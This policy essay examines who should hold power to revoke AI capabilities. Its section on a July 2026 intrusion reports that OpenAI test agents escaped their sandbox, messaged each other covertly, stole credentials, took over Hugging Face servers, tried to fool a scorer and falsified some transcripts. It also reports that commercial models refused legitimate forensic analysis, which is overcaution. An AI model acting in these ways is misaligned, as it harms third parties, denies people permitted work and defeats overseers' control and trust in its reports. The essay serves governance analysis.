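The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with little human supervision. Authority was missing in 5 of these incidents and technology in 30, compared with 34 and 25 for systems that assist a human decision and 467 and 71 for ordinary tools. If frontier models increasingly work as agents, new legal powers alone may achieve less than the overall figures suggest. The evidence for this is thin, however, because only 6 of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots.

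The result depends heavily on how Perez coded deepfakes and other fabricated media. Perez counted them as cases of missing authority because the law imposed no duty to remove them and offered no remedy across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably detect such material would call many of these cases technical. Harms from false or misleading information account for 236 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 236 were counted as technical, the share of cases attributed to missing authority would fall from 80 percent to 43 percent.

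The two models also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in about 60 percent on whether stopping it had been feasible. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are low partly because most incidents fall into one category, which makes chance agreement likely. Perez then rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

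The database contains only reported incidents. If a developer notices a fault and switches a system off before it hurts anyone, the public may never hear of it. Perez's figures therefore probably understate how often developers stop their own systems.

We also can't determine from these counts who should decide. Private decisions produced the most stops, but nearly every AI system has an operator who could act, whereas a court can act only when someone sues. We would need to know how many chances each holder had to act before comparing how well they used them. Wrongful revocations are mostly missing from a catalog of harms caused by AI, because a hospital's loss of a useful model for no good reason isn't usually counted as an AI incident. Few of the incidents involve frontier models. The agency orders include the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which is useful evidence about regulators but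 has little bearing on chatbots.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had an intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators all published accounts of it, which give more detail about timing than Perez's counts can.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to build a working attack. OpenAI ran the agents without the usual safeguards, to measure their full ability, in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score.

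1. On July 8, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, the internal service from which they downloaded software packages. They also began to leave one another messages in the names of its folders.
2. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on this message board.
3. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their own secret settings. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers.
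4. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrator access across several groups of servers.
5. By July 13, they had downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to its summary in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents carried out 44 percent of them on July 11, according to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions.

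Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied more than a thousand transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself when an AI-based monitoring system connected several weak signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the system did not mark the alert as critical, so the on-call team did not hear of it immediately, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports in *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Staff shut down the service that processed datasets and cut off the agents' access about two and a half days after the agents got in.

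Hugging Face then tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish investigating malicious code from using it, so the requests were blocked. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. Approving security teams for access in advance could reduce this problem.

Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. It did not know who was running the agents and had no power over them. OpenAI's tests continued after the intrusion ended, and on July 19, agents took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

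### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI's security software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and by 17:37 staff had begun to stop the tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI's staff discovered that their own agents were responsible. They discovered this four days after Hugging Face announced the attack and a week after the attack ended.

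OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

- **May 26:** A team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
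- **July 5:** After the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight UTC on July 8.

The June 27 decision to let the test run is the most damaging to the developer's claim that it knows best. OpenAI's staff had the authority and capacity to stop the test, and they had much of the relevant evidence. An outside holder of that authority might have made the same mistake, since nobody had seen agents organize like this before, but it would not have had its own test to finish.

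The incident only partly fits Perez's finding about agentic systems. OpenAI could have ended the June test, but its staff chose not to. The company is still building a tool to find and halt every test of a given type across all its systems, which suggests that in July it also lacked some of the technology.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedure and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behavior. Staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible but generous, because the company made it after learning what to look for. OpenAI has yet to specify who may decide to pause a system, isolate it or bring it back.

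Monitoring works only if the logs are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident, so the only public account of that response is the company's own.

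Anthropic also detected incidents late. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

### How long each stage took

The time to stop a system includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Review comes afterward. The table compares these stages in four cases.

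| Holder and case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: OpenAI's test, July 2026 | 11.5 days after agents regained internet access | Under 6 hours after the alert | About a day to block new tests, 10 days to shut down the last related model | OpenAI's report and an outside investigation, 38 days after the alert |
| Target: Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 2.5 days, including decision and execution | Included | Included | The company's own forensic account, 14 days after the attack ended |
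| Agency: Commerce Department, June 2026 | 2 days after release, by Amazon | About a day after Amazon's warning | Under 5 hours after the written order | 18 days, by the government itself |
| Court: DigiCert's certificates, 2024 | Left to the parties | About 7 hours | Within an hour | None, because the case ended first |

The cases are not fully comparable. OpenAI stopped a test, not a public product. The court order to delay DigiCert's revocation shows how fast a judge can rule, but not how fast one could assess a dangerous model. No government has yet used its own key to stop an AI model, and no group of key holders has voted to stop one, so neither has a record to compare.

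In OpenAI's case, nearly all the delay came from detection. Almost twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first move to stop them, and the decision took about 2 percent of that time. Giving the authority to stop the agents to someone who would decide faster would have saved a few hours at most, whereas detecting the problem on the first day would have prevented the whole intrusion.

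Microsoft, by contrast, completed all three stages in less than a day with Tay in 2016. Tay posted its offensive messages publicly, while OpenAI's agents worked inside a private test. Developers act quickly when the harm is public but are much less reliable when only they could have seen it.

Outsiders also raised the alarm first in both 2026 cases. Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Hugging Face caught the agents that OpenAI had missed. The developer's advantage is in carrying out a revocation. Its claim to detect problems first is weaker, which strengthens the case for regular outside evaluation.

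A fast decision can also be a poor one. In June, the Commerce Department acted within about a day and may have stopped a model without good reason, since Anthropic's tests later undercut the evidence it relied on. OpenAI's on-call team also decided quickly on June 27, and failed to stop a test that was out of control. In both cases, the people deciding had not understood what they were looking at.

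### Reporting deadlines

An agency can act only once it knows about a problem, and the law gives companies a long time to report one. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models specifies a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

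OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident one day after it made the connection, sooner than any of these fixed deadlines would have required. Shorter deadlines would help an agency investigate and prevent a repeat, but they would not have helped it stop this attack. The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and by then the agents had left Hugging Face's systems a week earlier.

A duty to report warning signs would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to tell an agency on June 27 that agents were using an internal service to get around its network, the agency would have had almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. But agents under test misbehave often, so the agency would also receive many minor reports and would need enough skilled staff to pick out the few that matter.

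### Harms that move faster than the holder

Automated cyberattacks can easily move faster than an agency or a court. An AI agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on July 11. If an agency had learned of the intrusion at that moment and acted as fast as the Commerce Department did in June, it would have stopped the agents at about nine the next evening. By then they had administrator access and many of the company's credentials, but they had not yet copied its source code. A judge as fast as the one in the DigiCert case would have stopped them around midnight on the first night, just as they were gaining administrator access.

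Even these times are optimistic, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were. Only the target and the developer could stop such an attack while it was happening. The company whose servers the agents used as a base might have cut them off there, but the agents had already found another route when one closed.

A model can give someone instructions for a weapon in seconds, while the person may need months to act on them. Revoking the capability the next day keeps the instructions from other users, but the first user still has them. No engineer, official or judge can act fast enough to prevent that first answer. Only a filter that checks each request can, so built-in safeguards are more important than 32 stops out of 241 would suggest. The most important decision for whoever holds the authority to revoke is then what the filter should block, and there is time to make it carefully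 before the model's release.

Other harms accumulate slowly enough for any holder to act. Australia's "robodebt" program used an automated system to send people false debt notices. The government itself stopped raising debts that way, and in 2019 a court canceled one of the debts. In 2020, an Italian court ruled that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change. Cases like these depend on disputed facts and on what the law permits, which courts and agencies are used to deciding. The argument that only the developer is fast enough does not apply to them, and a holder who takes several weeks to hear both sides will probably make a better decision than one who takes an hour.

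## Which holders can be pressured, bought or misused

A holder that is fast and well informed can still misuse its power. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a strict test for whether an industry has captured a regulator. Regulation must shift, consistently or repeatedly, from the public interest toward the industry's interest, and the industry must have intended the shift and acted to bring it about. For revocation, the test should also cover politicians and other outsiders who get a holder to serve their own interests.

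Capture differs from coercion, theft and honest error. Someone who threatens a holder into a single decision has coerced it, although repeated threats can capture it. A thief who uses stolen credentials leaves the holder's judgment intact. A holder that makes an honest error has misread the evidence but is still pursuing the right purpose. These failures need different remedies. Issuing a new key can fix a theft, but it doesn't fix capture, because a captured holder would misuse the new key too.

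The outcome alone rarely shows why a holder failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Capture, caution or misjudgment could each explain that.

Capture can prevent a justified revocation or cause an unjustified one. A company may persuade an agency to leave its dangerous model running, which Carpenter and Moss would call "corrosive" capture because it weakens regulation to spare the industry the costs of being regulated. A company may also get a rival's model switched off, and a politician may do the same to a critic's model. Capture that prevents a revocation is harder to notice, because there is no order for anyone to challenge.

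### The economic theory of capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies lack a government's power to compel people, so they try to direct how the government uses it. They usually succeed because a favorable rule is worth a great deal to a few firms, which lobby for it, and costs each voter so little that most never hear of it.

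Stigler expected an industry to prefer protection from new competitors over a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since it was created in 1938. Industries also try to suppress substitutes. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

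Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He found that states with shorter railroad hauls had stricter truck limits, and attributed this to the railroads, which feared trucks most over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest instead that states with long hauls may have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They also point out that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of the article, which is hard to explain if industries firmly control their regulators. The economist Sam Peltzman later revised the theory so that a regulator balances several groups and rarely gives one of them everything it wants.

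Some famous cases of regulatory capture turn out to be poorly supported. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because the railroads could use it. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss note that it only records what Olney expected. Historians also blamed established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a study found no sign of improper influence, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

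Moss and Carpenter conclude that most agencies suffer at most from "weak" capture, in which industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Only "strong" capture, which they think is rare, would justify abolishing the regulation or starting again. Evidence that AI companies influence an agency is therefore not enough reason to leave revocation to the companies. By the same standard, the June 2026 order alone is not enough to show capture, even though the first warning came from Amazon, which had its own commercial interests.

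### An agency that depends on a few laboratories

Frontier AI has all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as favoring regulatory capture: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

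A regulator can learn to talk credibly with developers without having built a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this interactional expertise, and warns that it becomes less adequate as systems become more opaque. The regulator must then rely on the developer to explain what a test result means. Moss and Carpenter describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's finding that regulators of complex industries may favor those industries because they need the industry's information, even while sincerely pursuing the public interest. Such a regulator may leave a dangerous capability in use even though it is not captured in the strict sense.

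Companies can also influence an agency through argument. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that shaping how people discuss and understand the issue is among the most common ways large AI companies influence regulation. The companies and their allies most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. Any of these arguments may be correct in a particular case, so an agency needs enough expertise of its own to judge when they are.

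A small budget can weaken an agency as much as a hostile law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a company that wanted a weak check would only have to keep CAISI understaffed. There are already signs that CAISI has less capacity than the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. These are only the published findings, but the models were built in CAISI's own country.

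Stigler's theory suggests that the leading laboratories would resist revocations of their own models but welcome a power that mainly threatened newcomers. Expensive duties can also put newcomers at a disadvantage, even if nobody lobbies for that result. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the rules for testing new drugs and the 2010 banking reforms burdened small firms most. A duty to build elaborate tools for partial shutdowns could do the same, which is a good reason to exempt small firms, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

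But the laboratories are also rivals, and each has an interest in reporting dangers that another would rather hide. An agency can learn things this way that no single laboratory would tell it, provided it checks their claims about each other.

Governments depend on the companies for expertise and also for the models that officials use in their work. An agency that relies on a model to detect cyberattacks would lose that help if it ordered a shutdown. It should therefore keep a second supplier, so that it can shut down the first supplier's model and still detect attacks.

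Economists have proposed dividing oversight among several regulators, because a company would then have to win over all of them. McCarty's work suggests that this could backfire in a complex industry by spreading scarce experts too thinly. For AI, it would be better to keep the technical staff in one agency and divide the decisions among several bodies that all see its evidence. That agency would then be the most valuable body to capture, so the others would need the right to order their own tests.

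### The cheapest way to capture each holder

Each holder has a weak point that costs less to exploit than the others.

| Holder | Cheapest way to capture it | Main safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A large investor or customer threatens to leave | An outside supervisor with separate funding and the power to stop a model | The supervisor still needs the developer's data |
| Agency | A political superior instructs or replaces its head | Fixed terms, written reasons and a public log of contacts | Politicians control the budget and later appointments |
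| Government with its own key | A political superior instructs the office that holds the key | A second signature from outside the executive branch | Officials can press the company informally instead |
| Escrow agent | Someone bribes or threatens its staff | Divided keys, two-person access and tamper-proof logs | The agent's own superiors can give the staff orders |
| Quorum | One body appoints enough of the members | Several appointing bodies and long, staggered terms | One pressure may move all the members |
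| Court | A party files where a sympathetic judge sits | One designated court that assigns judges at random | Judges may defer to security officials |

**The developer.** A developer's business depends on its investors and customers, so it will consider their interests without being bribed. An outside supervisor can counter that pressure only if the developer does not control the supervisor's income. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite as a warning Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while Enron paid it millions. They propose that all the laboratories pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, and that the person who can order a stop not report to the chief executive. This would protect a supervisor from pressure by a single laboratory. It would offer less protection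 if all the laboratories wanted lenient supervision and threatened to leave the fund together, so Congress would eventually have to make the payments compulsory.

**The agency.** A superior can change an agency's conduct with a single request. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Hadas Gold of CNN reported that CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later because the White House thought it would conflict with a planned executive order. CAISI's staff did not learn the reason, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The episode shows how easily elected leaders could also direct a revocation, though it is not evidence of capture, because they are entitled to direct an agency.

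The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that requiring government approval for new models "invites political capture". This objection is strong when the power has no published standard, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests, but weaker when officials must give reasons that a court can test. Moss and Carpenter credit public comment periods, press coverage and judicial review with protecting many US agencies from capture. An emergency order takes effect before any of these can check it, which makes it the most attractive power to misuse.

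**The escrow agent.** Bribing an escrow agent's clerk is easier than persuading an institution, and the bribery may look just like theft. If the key is split between two agents and both parts are necessary, a wrongful revocation requires corrupt staff at both, but one corrupt clerk can prevent a justified revocation by destroying or withholding a part. Backup copies reduce that danger but make the key easier to steal.

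Any threshold scheme has the same tradeoff, because a low threshold makes the power to revoke harder to block but easier to abuse. If two of five holders can order a stop, someone who captures two can order one to punish a critic, but someone protecting a dangerous model must capture four.

Appointing friendly members may be easier than winning over independent ones. If the president appoints all five members to five-year terms and one term ends each year, a new president would have chosen a majority within three years. With ten-year terms, one ending every two years, a president could fill only two seats in a four-year term unless someone resigned. Dividing the appointments among Congress, the courts and an allied government would slow this further, though it would not help if all five members feared the same government.

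If a court holds the authority, choosing a judge is easier than pressuring one, because federal judges are hard to remove. In some US court divisions, a single judge hears nearly every case, so a plaintiff who files there has in effect picked the judge. A developer could look for a judge who dislikes regulation, and an agency could look for one who trusts the agency. Sending every revocation case to one court that assigns judges at random would remove the choice, but it would also make appointments to that court more valuable to politicians.

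Neither a government nor a developer should have sole power to revoke a capability. A government that holds its own key can misuse it most easily, because the officials who want a revocation can carry it out without persuading a company, a judge or anyone else outside the government. A developer is the easiest holder to dissuade from revoking, because the pressure comes from its ordinary business.

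### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that control of advanced AI by a few people is dangerous even if the AI does exactly what they want. Anyone who seized power in the past needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which this could come about:

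- A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to its leader personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would remain hidden after the government or the army had adopted it.
- A small group could keep for itself the most capable systems for planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

An outsider who held the revocation power could stop such a group if the group depended on a hosted model. The power to stop a model is less dangerous than the power to direct it, because a holder who can only switch a model off cannot order it to attack anyone.

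A holder who can choose whose access to end could help a coup. A president could cut off Congress, the courts, journalists and state governments while the army kept its models. That would give one group exclusive access to the technology, one of the dangers Davidson and his co-authors describe. Blocking particular users is the mildest measure in most emergencies, but here it would be the most dangerous because, unlike a full suspension, it would leave the plotters with access.

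Under the Trump administration's rule, no company may disable a military AI system without federal approval. If the officials who must approve were plotting a coup, no company could lawfully stop the system they were using. Letting a company's chief executive decide instead would move the danger to the company, whose leaders might be the plotters or their allies.

The best holder for this purpose would be independent of both the army and the developer, such as a panel appointed by Congress and the courts. But such a panel would be a prime target for a foreign enemy, which could disarm the country by corrupting a few panel members. Requiring more votes to stop a military system than a public one would reduce that risk, but it would also slow the response to a coup.

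Revocation would be a limited defense, because nobody would think to use it against a secret loyalty that had escaped detection. Davidson and his co-authors mainly recommend preventive measures, such as auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most powerful models. A revocation power could undermine this shared access unless the law prevented its holder from cutting off institutions selectively.

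### ICANN and the Russian domains

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, faced a request to punish a country in 2022. On February 28, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, with three requests:

- revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily;
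- help revoke the security certificates of websites that used them;
- shut down the root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which help computers find addresses on the internet.

Fedorov argued that Russian websites were spreading propaganda that had made atrocities possible, and that attacks from Russia were keeping Ukrainians from communicating. He also planned to ask RIPE NCC, the region's internet address registry, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

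Marby refused Ukraine's request on March 2. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", as quoted in Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) reports that, for country domains, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorized parties in the country concerned, and that its policies do not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. Marby also warned that changing this process would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. IP Twins, a domain-name company, said that revocation would encourage sanctioned countries to build rival systems.

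Some Ukrainians were bitter about the refusal. In a message quoted in Teelucksingh (2022), *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions*, Oksana Prykhodko complained from Kyiv during the bombing that Elon Musk had sent satellite terminals for the shelters while ICANN and RIPE NCC had given Ukraine's networks no real support. The free-speech group Article 19 also sided with Ukraine against the invasion, but in *Human rights law calls for an open internet* it judged the refusal consistent with international human rights law. Disconnecting the domains would have hit Russians who opposed the war as well as the government's propagandists.

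ICANN withstood pressure from Ukraine, a sympathetic victim, while many governments and companies were imposing sanctions. Its narrow mandate made this easier, because Marby could refuse without judging the war or the websites. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* suggests that Ukraine overestimated ICANN's powers, so the refusal partly reflects a lack of authority rather than restraint.

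A holder of the power to revoke AI capabilities could not copy ICANN's position entirely, because ICANN exists to keep a service running and a holder with the same aim would never revoke anything. But the law could forbid the holder to revoke a capability as punishment for something else. The holder would then have to refuse a request to cut off every user in a country because of their government's conduct, but could still block a group using a model to attack hospitals. The rule would also have given a holder grounds to refuse if the Pentagon had asked it to switch off Claude because of Anthropic's contract terms.

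### Measuring resistance to capture

Nobody can yet rank these holders by their records, because too few have revoked an AI capability. There is also no agreed way to measure capture. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, regrets that society has not agreed on the warning signs of capture, and suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as one benchmark of the public interest. Using this benchmark for revocation would require Congress to pass a statute specifying when a capability should be stopped. Researchers could then check whether a holder departed from the statute more often for some companies than for others.

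Detecting capture would require records of the requests a holder refused as well as those it granted, because capture that prevents a revocation otherwise leaves no trace. Outcomes alone cannot show intent, but a log of who contacted the holder before each decision would help. Changes of government would provide another test. If an agency's revocations changed with the administration while the evidence stayed the same, politics would be the likely reason. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of US mine-safety enforcement that separated the effect of political appointees from that of the industry.

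These comparisons could take many years. Suppose a holder grants half the requests to stop models built by the government's allies, and 80 percent of equally strong requests to stop models built by its critics. Researchers would need about 40 requests of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and revocations may never be that common.

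An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give agency staff, judges and prospective quorum members the same files on past incidents, with the developer's name changed at random. A holder whose decisions depended on the name would be biased for or against that developer. Trained testers could also send escrow staff and key holders forged emergency orders or offers of money, much as companies test employees with fake phishing emails. Neither test would reproduce the pressure of a call from the White House or the loss of a major customer, but both could expose a weak holder before it received the power to revoke.

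## What makes the power to revoke legitimate

Even if nobody has captured the holder of the power to revoke, it may have no right to decide for everyone who uses a model. Whether it has that right is a moral question, separate from whether the law gave it the power and whether the public accepts it. No court ruled on whether the June 2026 order was lawful. In a poll taken a week after the order, about half of Americans thought the government should generally have the final say in such disputes. Neither fact settles whether the Commerce Department had the moral right to make Anthropic, through a letter that gave no specific reasons, switch off a tool that people around the world were using.

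### What the public accepts

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, while Anthropic's models were offline. On safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49 percent agreed that the government "should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree". Another 15 percent preferred the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35 percent were unsure. In the June dispute, 30 percent trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 percent did not know enough to say.

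In the same survey, 81 percent supported letting the federal government stop a company from releasing a system "if it is found to pose a risk". That wording leaves open who would find the risk and how large it would have to be. The question about who should have the final say also offered only two choices, the government and the companies, although many Americans would prefer someone else. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) and asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Forty-three percent trusted independent experts, 20 percent the federal government, 20 percent international bodies and 15 percent AI companies. Anthropic had an interest in the answers, but it published a result that ranked AI companies last.

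Opinion may also depend on what the government wants from a company. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, reported a poll of 1,976 US adults from February 25, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In the poll, 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35 percent were in favor, while 67 percent said companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products "even if the government disagrees". In February the government wanted a company to loosen its limits, but in June it imposed a stricter limit. Many people may side with whoever is more cautious, though the poll questions differ too much to prove it.

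Most people polled in Britain want a power to stop harmful AI, but most also fear that the government would not put the public interest first. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey of a panel recruited by random sampling, and Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* puts the sample at more than 3,500. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm to the public". In a later poll covered by Global Government Forum, 89 percent wanted a power to halt harmful AI and 85 percent wanted a power to remove it from public access. But CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 84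 percent feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest.

Most respondents to these polls had little to lose from a shutdown, but a dangerous model might harm them. Only 9 percent of the people Verasight asked had used Claude in the previous month. A majority can approve of a power that treats a minority unfairly, so the power's legitimacy must depend on something other than majority approval.

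### Two accounts of the right to decide

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz justified authority by how well it serves the people subject to it. Under his "normal justification thesis", one person has authority over another if the second person would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by using their own judgment. For example, a pharmacist must base dosage instructions on the patient's own reasons, such as recovering safely, and the patient should then follow the instructions instead of weighing those reasons again.

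A hospital that uses an AI model has reasons to treat its patients well and to avoid contributing to harm elsewhere. It cannot see what the model's other users are doing, so it will often serve those aims better by deferring to a holder who can. But Raz thought authority varies from person to person. The Commerce Department might have known better than a hospital whether Fable 5 was dangerous, but probably not better than a security team that had studied the jailbreak. This is another argument for exempting vetted defenders from an emergency order. Raz's thesis fits the developer that receives an order better than it fits the developer's customers, who have no choice about whether to obey once the model is offline.

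The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane started from a different problem in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Bodies such as the World Trade Organization make rules for people who never elected them, and there is no world democracy to supervise those bodies. Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. They propose that a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and act in line with its own stated goals and procedures.

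Outsiders can check these things only if the institution gives them reliable information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require accountability, which means some people can judge the institution's conduct against a standard and impose consequences. It isn't enough for the institution to answer to its creators. Other people it affects must be able to contest whom it answers to and for what.

The two accounts differ on who should hold the power to revoke. By Raz's test, the developer has the best claim in the first minutes of a technical emergency, because it knows the model and can choose the narrowest remedy. That claim weakens when the developer has a reason to misjudge, as OpenAI did in June when it had a test to finish. A quorum whose members examine the evidence separately might decide better if it has a few days. A court would handle disputed facts well but an unfamiliar jailbreak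 poorly. Giving a government its own key would not improve its decisions, and may make them worse by removing the company's chance to object.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about international institutions, but if their test is extended to these holders, the developer ranks lowest. It answers to investors and customers, and the future victims of an attack are usually neither. A court ranks higher because it publishes its reasons and a higher court can reverse it, although people who cannot sue have little influence over it. An agency acting under a clear statute does nearly as well at home but not abroad. A quorum could rank highest if it included users and allied governments and published its votes, but a quorum whose members the developer chose privately would be hardly better than the developer alone.

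Accountability should carry more weight for now, because nobody yet knows which holder of the power would decide best. A holder that must publish its reasons and face appeals will at least produce the evidence needed to apply Raz's test.

### What a legitimate revocation needs

Critics of the June order asked for similar safeguards. Krikorian wants a "governed act" with a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Maldonado wants written notice, a chance to respond and repair, defined timelines and an appeal. Rasser adds strict time limits and proportionality. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". None of them asks for a remedy for users who lose access by mistake, but one should be included because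 the other safeguards will sometimes fail.

| Requirement | Developer | Agency | Government with its own key | Quorum | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior legal basis | Its contracts | Clear in the EU, doubtful in the US | Needs a new law | Needs a law or a contract | Needs a law that the company has probably broken |
| Published standard | Vague policies | In the EU, but not in the June order | Depends on the law | Depends on its rules | Yes |
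| Notice and reasons | Mostly at its discretion | No specific reasons in June | A lapsed license may come with neither | Only if its rules require them | Yes, though notice may come afterward |
| Proportion | Can filter one ability | Limited by the developer's tools | Blunt, especially through chips | Limited by the developer's tools | Can tailor an order if someone explains the options |
| Expiry | None | None in the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless the law sets one | Easy to add | 14 days for an emergency order, with extensions |
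| Appeal | A customer can sue | To a court | Hard if officials only withhold a renewal | Needs a law or a contract | To a higher court |
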